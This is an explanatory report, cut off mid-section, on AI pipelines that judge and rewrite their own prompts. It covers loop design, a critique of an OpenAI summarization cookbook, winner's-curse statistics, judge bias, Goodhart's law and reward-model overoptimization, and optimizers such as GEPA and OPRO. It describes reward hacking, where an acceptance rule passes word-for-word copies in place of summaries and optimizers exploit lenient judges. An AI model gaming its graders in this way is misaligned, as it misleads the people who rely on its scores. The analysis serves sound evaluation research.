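# AI pipelines that judge and rewrite their own prompts, and whether they improve as models improve

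## How a loop of judging and rewriting works

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, which consists of the instructions, examples and data it receives each time someone uses it. Most people who build products on a model cannot change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds, but they can change the prompt. At first, people looked for wording that gets better results themselves. Developers now use models to do much of this work.

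A pipeline is a program that chains several model calls together. One model attempts the task, another scores the attempts, and another rewrites the prompt. The pipeline keeps the new prompt if the scores are good enough, then starts again. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as propose, evaluate and select, with a "frozen" model whose weights don't change. Rising scores in such a loop may not mean better work. It is also unclear whether a stronger model makes the loop better at improving its results or only gives it a higher starting point.

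The scoring step matters because rewriting without it makes instructions worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written instruction documents, known as skills, with no task, test or judgment to guide them. Every model did worse on every benchmark with the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, scores fell by an average of 15 points after thirty rounds. The rewrites became more like what the model would have written on its own, and they first lost the expert knowledge that the model lacked.

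### The parts and the algorithm

The task model does the work that the developer wants to improve. A grader is anything that turns an output into a score, such as a comparison with an answer key or a few lines of code. A judge is a language model used as a grader, which scores outputs against written criteria. The optimizer, usually also a language model, proposes a new prompt based on the old prompt, some outputs and the graders' feedback.

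Some designs add a meta-judge, which evaluates the judge's verdicts or revises the judge's instructions. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by their inputs. A judge receives the prompt and the answers, and a meta-judge also receives the judge's evaluation, which it validates, corrects or criticizes.

The examples also need to be divided into a selection set, whose scores decide which prompt is kept, and a held-out set, which plays no part in choosing prompts or giving feedback. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), for instance, used 540 hand-labelled model outputs to tune a judge's prompt and set aside another 108, also hand-labelled. The prompt was revised until the judge's scores came closer to the labels on the 540, and the finished prompt was then checked on the 108. Picking the prompt that did best on the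 108 would have turned those outputs into a second selection set.

With these parts, the basic loop is short:

1. Start with a prompt *p* and compute its score on the selection set.
2. Run the task model with *p* on some examples and collect the outputs.
3. Have the judge, or other graders, score the outputs and explain what is wrong with them.
4. Give the optimizer *p*, the outputs and the explanations, and have it write a new prompt *p′*.
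5. Run the task model with *p′* on the selection set and score the results.
6. Apply the acceptance rule. The simplest one replaces *p* with *p′* if *p′* scored higher, and otherwise keeps *p*.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the score reaches a target or the budget runs out.
8. Score the final prompt on the held-out set.

If *M*(*p*, *x*) is the task model's output on example *x* and *J* is the judge's score for that output, the score of a prompt on *n* examples is the average

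S(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ J(*xᵢ*, M(*p*, *xᵢ*)).

Step 6 depends entirely on this score, which can be wrong in two ways. First, language models give different outputs on different tries, so the score can change even if the prompt stays the same. Zeng and colleagues treat an observed score as true quality plus random noise, where true quality is the average score over many repeated evaluations. Averaging more evaluations reduces the noise. Second, the judge may consistently reward the wrong thing, and repeating the evaluation doesn't correct this because the average contains the same error.

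### What a loop can revise

A loop can revise as little as a single output. The model drafts an answer, receives criticism of it and tries again. Arize, which sells monitoring tools, classes this as adaptation within a run on its page *Self-improving agents*, because the benefit ends with the task. The prompt stays the same for the next user.

A change to the task prompt affects every later run. Developers increasingly revise the whole harness this way, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this for an agent that reviews a fictional company before an acquisition. The pipeline records five runs, collects comments on them from people and models, turns the comments into reusable tests, and ranks changes to the harness for the coding agent Codex to make.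 OpenAI lets the developer decide how much to automate, but describes a common starting point in which a person approves each change before it takes effect.

A loop can also revise the judge's prompt. Scores could then rise because the outputs improved or because the judge became more lenient, so the revision needs a standard outside the judge, usually human labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy, a library for optimizing prompts, to add labelled examples to a judge's instructions. The examples came from 20 human-scored items. On 10 other items, a small sample, the judge's agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. *AutoRefine* (2026) replaces human labels with the outcomes of software work, which are noisy, and adds a teacher model that explains each label or withholds it. Other methods have the model grade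 its own verdicts, and one of them, Meta-Rewarding, also retrains the model's weights.

Last, a loop can revise the optimizer's own instructions. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) does this for judging. The model uses a "meta prompt" to write an evaluation prompt with criteria suited to each example, and after each batch it rewrites the meta prompt using feedback on its judgments. When the meta prompt grows too long, the model condenses it to about half its length. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026), an agent forecasts the effect of a change before testing it, then uses the results to improve its forecasts. The system can improve how it proposes changes as well as how it solves tasks, and it beat HyperAgents, an earlier self-modifying system, in all four domains Zhao tried.

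This last kind of revision comes closest to what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, where each gain makes the next one easier. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) argues that repeated optimization alone does not establish it. A loop that rewrites only the task prompt keeps the same optimizer no matter how many rounds it runs. Wen finds that some systems do get better at producing updates in limited settings, but that no study yet shows reliable acceleration.

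### Two meanings of meta-prompting

Developers often call the rewriting step meta-prompting. OpenAI's tutorial *Meta Prompting* defines the term as using a language model to generate or improve prompts, typically with a stronger model writing for a weaker one. In the tutorial's example, the reasoning model o1-preview expands a one-line request for a news summary into a longer prompt that also asks for the news category, tags and a sentiment analysis. A judge then scores the new summaries higher on four of five criteria. The higher scores are unsurprising, because each of those four criteria rewards at least one of these additions, which the developers had told o1-preview to make.

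*Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024) uses the term differently. A single model acts as a conductor, which breaks a question into pieces, writes instructions for "expert" copies of itself, and combines their answers. Each expert receives only what the conductor passes on. With GPT-4 and a tool for running Python code, this method beat standard prompting by 17.1% averaged over the paper's tasks. The conductor writes new prompts for each question and doesn't reuse them, and its own instructions stay the same for every task. From here on, this report uses "meta-prompting" in OpenAI's sense, which is using a prompt to make a model write or revise other prompts.

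### A worked example: summarizing drug applications

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025) gives complete code for a loop of this kind. OpenAI and the consultancy Bain collaborated on it for OpenAI's cookbook, a collection of runnable tutorials. The task model, GPT-5 by default, summarizes sections of the documents that drug companies submit to regulators. The dataset has about 70 sections from a sample filing for a hyperpolarized pyruvate injection, and the demonstration loop runs on the first five. The starting prompt tells the model only that it is a summarization assistant and should produce a summary.

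Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

- A Python function holds a list of chemical names. It finds those that occur in the section and returns the share that also occur, letter for letter, in the summary. The pass threshold is 0.8.
- Another Python function checks length against a target of 100 words. Anything from 80 to 120 words gets full marks, and outside that band each word costs a hundredth of a point, so a summary of 220 words gets zero. The threshold is 0.85.
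- A text-similarity grader represents the section and the summary as lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the two texts have similar content. The threshold is 0.85.
- A judge, GPT-4.1, rates how well the summary preserves the important technical facts. The threshold is again 0.85. Its criteria do not mention brevity.

When a summary fails, the loop revises only the task prompt. The optimizer receives a metaprompt with four slots: the current prompt, the section, the summary and the reasons for failure. Each reason from the chemical, length and similarity graders is a stock sentence, such as a complaint that the summary left out some chemical names, while the judge writes its own explanation. The rest of the metaprompt is a fixed instruction to write a more specific prompt that will make the task model preserve all explicit information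 "without paraphrasing or omission".

Each section gets up to three attempts. A summary passes if at least three quarters of the graders pass it, or if the average of the four scores reaches 0.85. Unlike step 6 of the basic algorithm, the code never compares the new prompt with the old one. It installs each rewrite before testing it, and the acceptance rule only determines when to stop rewriting. If the third attempt fails, the optimizer writes another prompt, and the code uses it on the next section without testing it first.

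### One summary, two verdicts

Before running the loop, Kwatra and colleagues test the graders on one summary, but the pass marks they print do not match the thresholds they state.

| Grader | Printed score | Printed result | Stated threshold | Result under that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 0.50 | fail | 0.80 | fail |
| Length | 0.80 | pass | 0.85 | fail |
| Text similarity | 0.91 | pass | 0.85 | pass |
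| Judge | 0.80 | pass | 0.85 | fail |

In the printed results, three of the four graders pass, which is exactly the required share, so the loop would accept the summary even though the chemical grader found only half of the names it was checking for. Under the stated thresholds, only text similarity passes and the average score of 0.753 is well short of 0.85, so the loop would reject the same summary and rewrite the prompt. All four scores are the same in both cases, so whether the optimizer runs depends on a difference of 0.05 in two thresholds.

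The score of 0.5 is misleading. Only two names on the grader's list occur in the printed section: "Water" and "P", the symbol for phosphorus, which the grader matches in section numbers and in the word "Pyruvate". The summary also contains a capital P, but it has "water" in lower case, so it scores one out of two. It names the drug substance, [1-13C]pyruvic acid, several times, but the grader doesn't count this because its list spells the name with a capital P. If the loop had rejected this summary, the optimizer would have received the standard feedback about missing chemical names and tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

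The judge's verdict is also odd. Its explanation mentions that key information is missing, yet its own criteria define a score of 0.8 as excellent work with all the main facts present.

Editing probably caused some of this mismatch. The summary has 80 words, so the length function as printed would give it 1.0, while a version without the tolerance band would give the 0.8 that appears in the output. The judge's template also takes the summary from a field that, according to OpenAI's guide to its Evals service, holds text generated during the evaluation run, but the printed code generates no text during the run. A judge that received no summary would be very unlikely to return 0.8. The scores most likely came from an earlier version of the code. With the length score corrected to 1.0, two graders pass, the average is 0.803, and the loop still rejects the summary. Running the code to check this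 explanation will require adapting it, because OpenAI scheduled the Evals service to shut down on November 30, 2026. OpenAI (2026) recommends the open-source tool Promptfoo as a replacement.

### The same rule over a whole run

In the cookbook's log of a full run, the original prompt averaged 0.805 on the first section and failed. The first rewrite averaged 0.720 and also failed. The second averaged 0.762 but passed, because three graders passed it. The acceptance rule therefore rejected the original prompt and accepted a rewrite with a lower average. A rule that required a rewrite to beat the original on the same section would have rejected both rewrites. Elsewhere in the cookbook, Kwatra and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of a target average. With that target, the original prompt would have passed without any rewriting.

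By the fifth section the loop had reached its fifth rewrite, which averaged 0.802 over the three sections where the loop scored it. The original prompt scored slightly higher, 0.805, but on a single, different section. It is unclear from these scores which prompt is better, because the loop never ran both on the same examples, as it would have with a common selection set. Kwatra and colleagues still conclude that the self-evolving prompt "worked".

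They also say that the loop finishes by restoring the prompt with the highest total score across all the sections it handled. This would favour whichever prompt the loop had used most often. The code instead restores the last prompt that passed. Both rules happen to pick the fifth rewrite here.

The content of that prompt is more worrying than how the loop chose it. The prompt is meant for a summarizer, yet it demands output identical to the source in content and structure, and one line begins "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret". The metaprompt's insistence on keeping everything encourages this, and the acceptance rule doesn't prevent it. A word-for-word copy of a section longer than 220 words would score 1 for chemical names, 0 for length, 1 for similarity and presumably close to 1 from a judge whose criteria reward completeness. It would pass, because the rule allows an output to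 fail one of the four graders. The last two sections in the log passed with totals of 2.950 and 3.000 out of 4, which is about what copies would earn. That they were copies is a guess, because the log omits the separate scores. Raising the score without doing the task better is known as reward hacking, and the rule would allow it here without any model intending it.

A held-out set would not catch this by itself, because the same graders would pass copies there too. Catching it takes a different measure, such as a person reading the summaries. A held-out set can catch a prompt that fits only the handful of sections it was tuned on, but the cookbook's loop doesn't use one. Kwatra and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback. They then run the same graders with GEPA, a more elaborate optimizer, and credit it with training on one dataset and validating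 on another. In their code, however, the validation examples are the first tenth of the training file and are not removed from it.

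## What statistical theory predicts when a loop keeps whatever scores better

Greedy acceptance, the simplest acceptance rule, keeps a rewrite only if it beats the current prompt on the selection set. It can still accept a worse prompt, because scores are noisy. Picking the highest score favours prompts that scored well by chance, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if each score would be unbiased on its own. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

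### How much of a winning score is luck

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) model greedy acceptance as selection under noise. In each round the optimizer writes K rewrites of the current prompt, and the loop measures how much each one gains in accuracy over the current prompt on *n* selection items. Each measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = Δ + *c* + η

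- Δ is the rewrite's true effect on accuracy. Across rewrites it has an average μ, the proposal bias, and a standard deviation *s*, the proposal spread.
- *c* is the shared error. All the rewrites compete with the same prompt on the same items, so if that prompt was unlucky there, they all look better than they are.
- η is the individual error, which is each rewrite's own luck. Its variance is *v*/*n*, where *v* is half the item-to-item variance of the difference between two rewrites' results.

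Hu and Tang assume that these parts are independent and normally distributed. The measured gains within a round then have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *v*/*n*), and real differences account for a share h² = *s*²/σ² of their variance. The last symbol, κ, is the expected value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for sixteen.

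On average, the best-looking rewrite leads its round's average by σκ. Only the share h² of that lead is real, so the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

(1 − h²)·σ·κ.

The shared error is missing from this formula because it averages zero on fresh items. It cannot change which rewrite scores highest, but it can change whether that rewrite outscores the current prompt.

In a hypothetical example, K = 4, the true spread is 2 percentage points and *v* = 0.06, which is roughly its value when two rewrites get different results on 12% of items.

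| In percentage points, except h² | 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error, √(*v*/*n*) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Spread of measured gains, σ | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Real share of the variance, h² | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Winner's measured lead, σκ | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Winner's real lead, h²σκ | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Overstatement, (1 − h²)σκ | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The larger set gives a more honest score and also a better choice, since the winner's real lead grows from 0.6 to 1.6 points.

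### How accuracy can fall while every change shows a gain

The overstatement doesn't depend on μ, so it is just as large when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose the rewrites in the example lower accuracy by 5 points on average (μ = −5). With 16 items, the best-scoring rewrite appears to raise accuracy by an average of 1.6 points (−5 + 6.6) but actually lowers it by an average of 4.4 points (−5 + 0.6). With 256 items, the best-scoring rewrite appears to lower accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, so the loop will usually keep the current prompt.

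Hu and Tang analyze the extreme case where all rewrites are equally harmful. If the loop draws fresh items each round and accepts a rewrite with probability *p*, accuracy falls each round by an average of *p* times the harm from one rewrite. Every accepted rewrite still shows a measured gain, because the loop accepts nothing else. Generating more rewrites per round speeds up the decline, since the best-scoring of many is more likely to beat the current prompt by chance.

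In theory, a stricter acceptance rule fixes this. If the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single round is −μ*e*²/*s*², where *e*² is the noise variance of a measured gain. If *e*² is *v*/*n*, the threshold in the example is about 3 points with 256 items. With 16 items it is about 47 points, so a loop with rewrites this poor should accept almost none of them.

### What changes when the loop reuses its items

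Most loops reuse one selection set for the whole run instead of drawing fresh items, so the formula no longer describes them after the first accepted change. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but was accepted because it got 13 of 16 items right, or 81%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 75% will get 12 right on average, and the loop will reject it at that score. Every later rewrite has to beat a score that the current prompt reached partly by luck, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

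Lock-in can block real improvements, but it also blocks harmful changes that would otherwise pass by luck. It is weaker when rewrites closely resemble the current prompt, because they tend to get the same items right and so share much of its luck. In a small comparison with three runs per version, Hu and Tang tested loops that drew a new selection set of 64 items every round. These loops accepted 33 changes, against 16 for loops with a fixed set, but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. This is weak evidence, since the fresh-set loops also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, but it fits the idea that lock-in protects a loop when most of the optimizer's rewrites are harmful.

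### Testing the model

Hu and Tang tested the statistical model on loops in which small, openly available Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). In each round, the loop generated four rewrites based on four of the task model's mistakes and scored them using an answer key. In some runs, the researchers also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to measure its actual performance.

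The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the setting, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger optimizers barely changed this. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own instructions, 7% of later rewrites helped on TREC and 20% on Banking77. Its first rewrites added about 26 points on TREC, compared with 7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and supplied essentially all of its final gain. At least among these small models, the better one gained more from the first rewrite but was no better at improving the prompt after that.

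The predicted winner's curse was about the right size. For changes accepted in the first round, before any reuse, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average excess was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. Some individual predictions were much less accurate. On Banking77, for example, the excess was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that average included only four changes. For later changes, the excess with 16 items was 5.2 points, below the 9.7 given by the fresh-set formula, as expected under lock-in.

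Hu and Tang then ran a larger study after fixing their hypotheses in writing. The table shows results for its greedy loops, and each figure is based on eight runs. Inflation is the final prompt's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
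| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

As predicted, inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 items in the selection set to 1–5 points with 256, although the drop on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. The theory also predicts that a larger selection set should lead to better prompts. It did on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was within the noise. Finally, the theory allows accuracy to fall while the selection score rises. This happened on Banking77 in earlier exploratory runs, but it did not clearly happen in the larger study, where the selection score rose by 12.5 points and accuracy stayed about where it had started.

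The same optimism showed up in two established optimizers: GEPA, which writes new prompts by reflecting on failures, and MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation score on TREC implied a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it implied a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. The largest average overstatement was 26.5 points for GEPA, in longer runs, and 6.6 for MIPROv2. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts, and Hu and Tang note that GEPA had already used the validation set to build the pool from which it picks the winner. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set. For the same budget, a small set let it try many more prompts, which may have made up for the worse choices. The overstated scores are the optimizers' internal ones, not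 published results on separate test data.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Demanding stronger evidence should reduce the number of bad changes a loop accepts by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a betting test. The loop runs the old and new prompts on the same items and ignores items where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the new prompt for each remaining item, so its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the new prompt is right and halved if the old one is. The loop accepts the new prompt if the wealth ever reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair at best, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20, no matter when the loop stops. This guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a run that tests hundreds of useless rewrites will still accept some.

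ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Under greedy acceptance, 30 to 42% of accepted changes did not improve performance on separate audit items. With the betting test, the only accepted change was removing the planted instruction. In a second setup, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, mostly useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Loops with the betting test accepted less than one change per run on average and stayed where they started.

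Hu and Tang found no such benefit over whole runs. They compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules, using 16 selection items:

- A rule that estimates μ and *s* from pilot runs and accepts a rewrite only if its expected true effect is positive ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average.
- Choosing the winner on one half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below.
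- McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below on TREC with the smaller and larger model.

The first two differences could be chance, but neither points toward an improvement. On single decisions with fresh items, the pilot-based rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. That advantage disappeared in complete runs on reused items, perhaps because lock-in was already making greedy acceptance accept fewer changes.

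The two sets of results are compatible. The planted improvement was so large that a few dozen items were enough to detect it, and when no real gain exists, rejecting everything is the best policy. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops improved over several rounds, and a strict test on 16 items misses most such steps. The betting test needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is hard to reach with 16 items. In three exploratory TREC runs by Hu and Tang, a variant of this test accepted no changes, while greedy loops gained 15.8 points.

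Measuring the result on items that the loop never used for selection does reliably help. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest prompts on 64 such items, which removed the average bias in the reported gain. For loops with 16 selection items, it also cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that distinguishing gains of a few points from noise takes a few hundred items. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evaluate the tuning procedure instead of the single prompt that happened to win. They repeatedly split a separate pool of items, use one part to weight the finalists and the other to score them, and average the results.

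### Errors that more data does not remove

Hu and Tang scored answers against a key, so their errors came mostly from which items happened to be in the selection set. A judge adds errors of its own. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer benchmark questions and score one another's answers. With one answer to each of *n* questions and *k* judges drawn at random from a panel of *P*, the variance of a model's average score is

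(question + answer + residual/*k*)/*n* + (judge/*k*)·(*P* − *k*)/(*P* − 1),

where each word stands for the variance from that source. More questions shrink the first term. The second comes from some judges being stricter than others, and only more judges shrink it. For GPT-5.2 on the 80 questions of the benchmark MT-Bench, with one judge, their estimates put the first term at 0.016 and the second at 0.339. Doubling the number of questions would halve the first and leave the second as it is. Using the whole panel removes the second term, but any bias that all five judges share remains. Zhu and colleagues also found that more capable models gave more consistent answers, so the random part shrank with capability, while the differences between judges did not.

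A loop with one unchanging judge avoids part of this problem. If the judge scores every output half a point too high, the comparison between the old and new prompts is unaffected. An error that differs between the two prompts can still bias it. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) shows that a judge equally accurate on both versions of a product only rescales the measured effect, while unequal accuracy can reverse its sign.

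Suppose, as a made-up example, that an old prompt produces good outputs 70% of the time and a new one 65%. The judge passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, so it passes 69% of the old prompt's outputs and 65.5% of the new prompt's. The measured loss is 3.5 points instead of 5, but the loop still correctly keeps the old prompt. Now suppose the new prompt also makes bad outputs look more polished, so the judge passes 40% of the new prompt's bad outputs. The new prompt's pass rate rises to 72.5%, and a real loss of 5 points becomes a measured gain of 3.5. Testing on more items, even a million, would make the estimate of that gain more precise but would not correct it.

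Rewriting a prompt can easily produce errors of this kind, because each new version changes the outputs the judge assesses. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem when an unchanged judge scores successive releases of an agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that an optimizer can exploit a judge that is lenient in a consistent direction. A stricter acceptance rule doesn't protect against this, because it still treats the judge's average verdict as the truth.

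### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart and explains four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Two matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure partly selects for noise, which is the winner's curse again. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual outputs for which the measure and the goal no longer correlate.

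With normally distributed noise, the regressional kind makes results disappointing, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. The downward drift described earlier can happen even so, because if most rewrites are harmful, even a higher-scoring one can have a lower expected true value than the current prompt. The shape of the noise matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

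The classic measurements come from training. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and developers then optimize a language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized GPT-3-style models against the proxies, and watched both scores. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the output with the best proxy score from many samples, the gold score followed

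R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and beyond α/β the outputs are worse than with no optimization. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Because ordinary noise can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, and go on rewarding length after it stops helping.

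Larger proxies and more preference data postponed the decline in gold score. Enlarging the model being optimized made little difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same *d*, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can manipulate the reward model on purpose, which theirs could not.

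*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They found that it grows roughly with the square root of the optimization budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once data is the limit, doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, so a thousand would have to become a trillion. Optimizing harder without that data risks over-optimization.

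These curves describe choosing among outputs or retraining weights, and their constants don't carry over to prompt rewriting. A prompt loop also tries far fewer candidates. But the conditions for the decline are the same, because the scorer is imperfect and stays fixed while the outputs change to suit it.

### What a model can gain from its own verdicts

In many loops, the same model does the task and judges the results, so it is unclear where any improvement could come from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that self-evaluation can't give a model information it doesn't have. But the model may have knowledge that it rarely uses, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. They use "sharpening" to mean shifting a model toward the answers it rates highest. The rating can be the same model's verdict as a judge, but their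 theorems use a simpler rating, the probability that the model assigns to an answer.

In this account, two things limit what a loop can achieve. The first is how well the model rates answers, since sharpening helps only if the answers it rates higher are actually better. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely next word at each step.

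The second limit is coverage, or how often the model already produces its preferred answer. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, which is the average across questions of 1 divided by that answer's probability. If the model gives its preferred answer 1% of the time on every question, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, a method that only samples and rates answers needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coefficient. Once the model gives its preferred answer more than half the time, choosing the most likely next word at each step already finds it, so sharpening toward that answer adds little.

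The first limit doesn't apply to a loop with an answer key or human labels, because these add outside information. When a loop relies on its own verdicts, a stronger model could make the improvement larger or smaller. Its verdicts may be more accurate, which leaves more to gain, but its first answer may also more often be the one it prefers, which leaves less. The balance depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's outputs improve when its own verdicts are used to filter or reweight them.

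## Controlled experiments on optimizers scored against answer keys

Scoring outputs against an answer key removes the judge from the pipeline, so any failure to improve has to come from the optimizer, the selection rule or the task. Researchers have tested most of the well-known prompt optimizers on benchmarks with known answers.

### The first optimizers

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced them. It then scores each proposed instruction by how often a model following it answers correctly, first on a few examples and then on more if the instruction scores well. On 24 simple language tasks, the selected instructions did at least as well as those written by people. APE can also ask for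 variations on the best instructions and repeat the process, but this rarely changed the top instruction, so Zhou and colleagues left it off by default.

APE's optimizer isn't shown the mistakes a prompt produces. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProTeGi, which does show them to the optimizer. In neural network training, a gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. ProTeGi uses a written criticism of the prompt instead. It runs the prompt on 64 examples and shows the optimizer four mistakes at a time. The optimizer describes what in the prompt could have caused them, then edits the prompt to fix the problem. The four best prompts go on to the next round.

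On four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, ProTeGi's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was on average 15.3% higher than the starting prompt's and 3.9% higher than that of an APE-style search. However, Pryzant and colleagues reported the highest test score among the final prompts. This means they used the test set to select a prompt, which inflates the gain over the single starting prompt.

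*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the optimizer a history of earlier prompts and their scores instead of criticism. The metaprompt lists these prompts from worst to best, along with a few example questions. The best instruction OPRO found for the math problems in GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. A similar step-by-step instruction that APE had found reached only 58.8%. Some of the early gains from prompt optimization probably came from this extreme sensitivity to wording.

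Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues published the same year, evolves a population of prompts and also rewrites the instructions the optimizer uses to change them. DSPy extended the idea from single prompts to programs made of several model calls, or modules, each with its own prompt. It can run a program on training examples and add the successful runs to the prompts as demonstrations.

MIPROv2, an optimizer in DSPy, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. Its heaviest setting proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, according to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The optimizer then fits a statistical model of which combinations score well and uses it to select which combinations to try next.

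### How GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) to learn from written feedback, as ProTeGi does, but GEPA works on programs with several modules and keeps a growing pool of candidates. It uses one set of examples for feedback and another as the selection set.

1. Start a pool that contains only the original program, and score it on every selection example.
2. Choose a program from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
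3. Run the program on a minibatch of three feedback examples and record the traces, meaning each module's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
4. Score the outputs and attach any available explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search failed to find.
5. Give the optimizer the module's prompt, the traces and the feedback. It reflects in words on what went wrong and rewrites that module's prompt.
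6. Run the changed program on the same three examples, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
7. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until the budget runs out, then return the program with the highest average on the selection set.

The three examples serve only as a cheap screen, since scoring a candidate on the full selection set takes up to 300 runs.

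The rewritten prompts are often much longer than the originals. One program answers questions that need several searches. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds that the second query should look for whatever the first search missed. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. GEPA's metaprompt encourages this kind of detail by instructing the optimizer to include niche facts about the task, because the task model may not have them later.

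### Why GEPA keeps candidates with low averages

In step 2, GEPA chooses which program to rewrite by comparing scores on each selection example separately. If it always chose the program with the highest average score, it would tend to use its budget on small variations of one idea. The scores below are invented.

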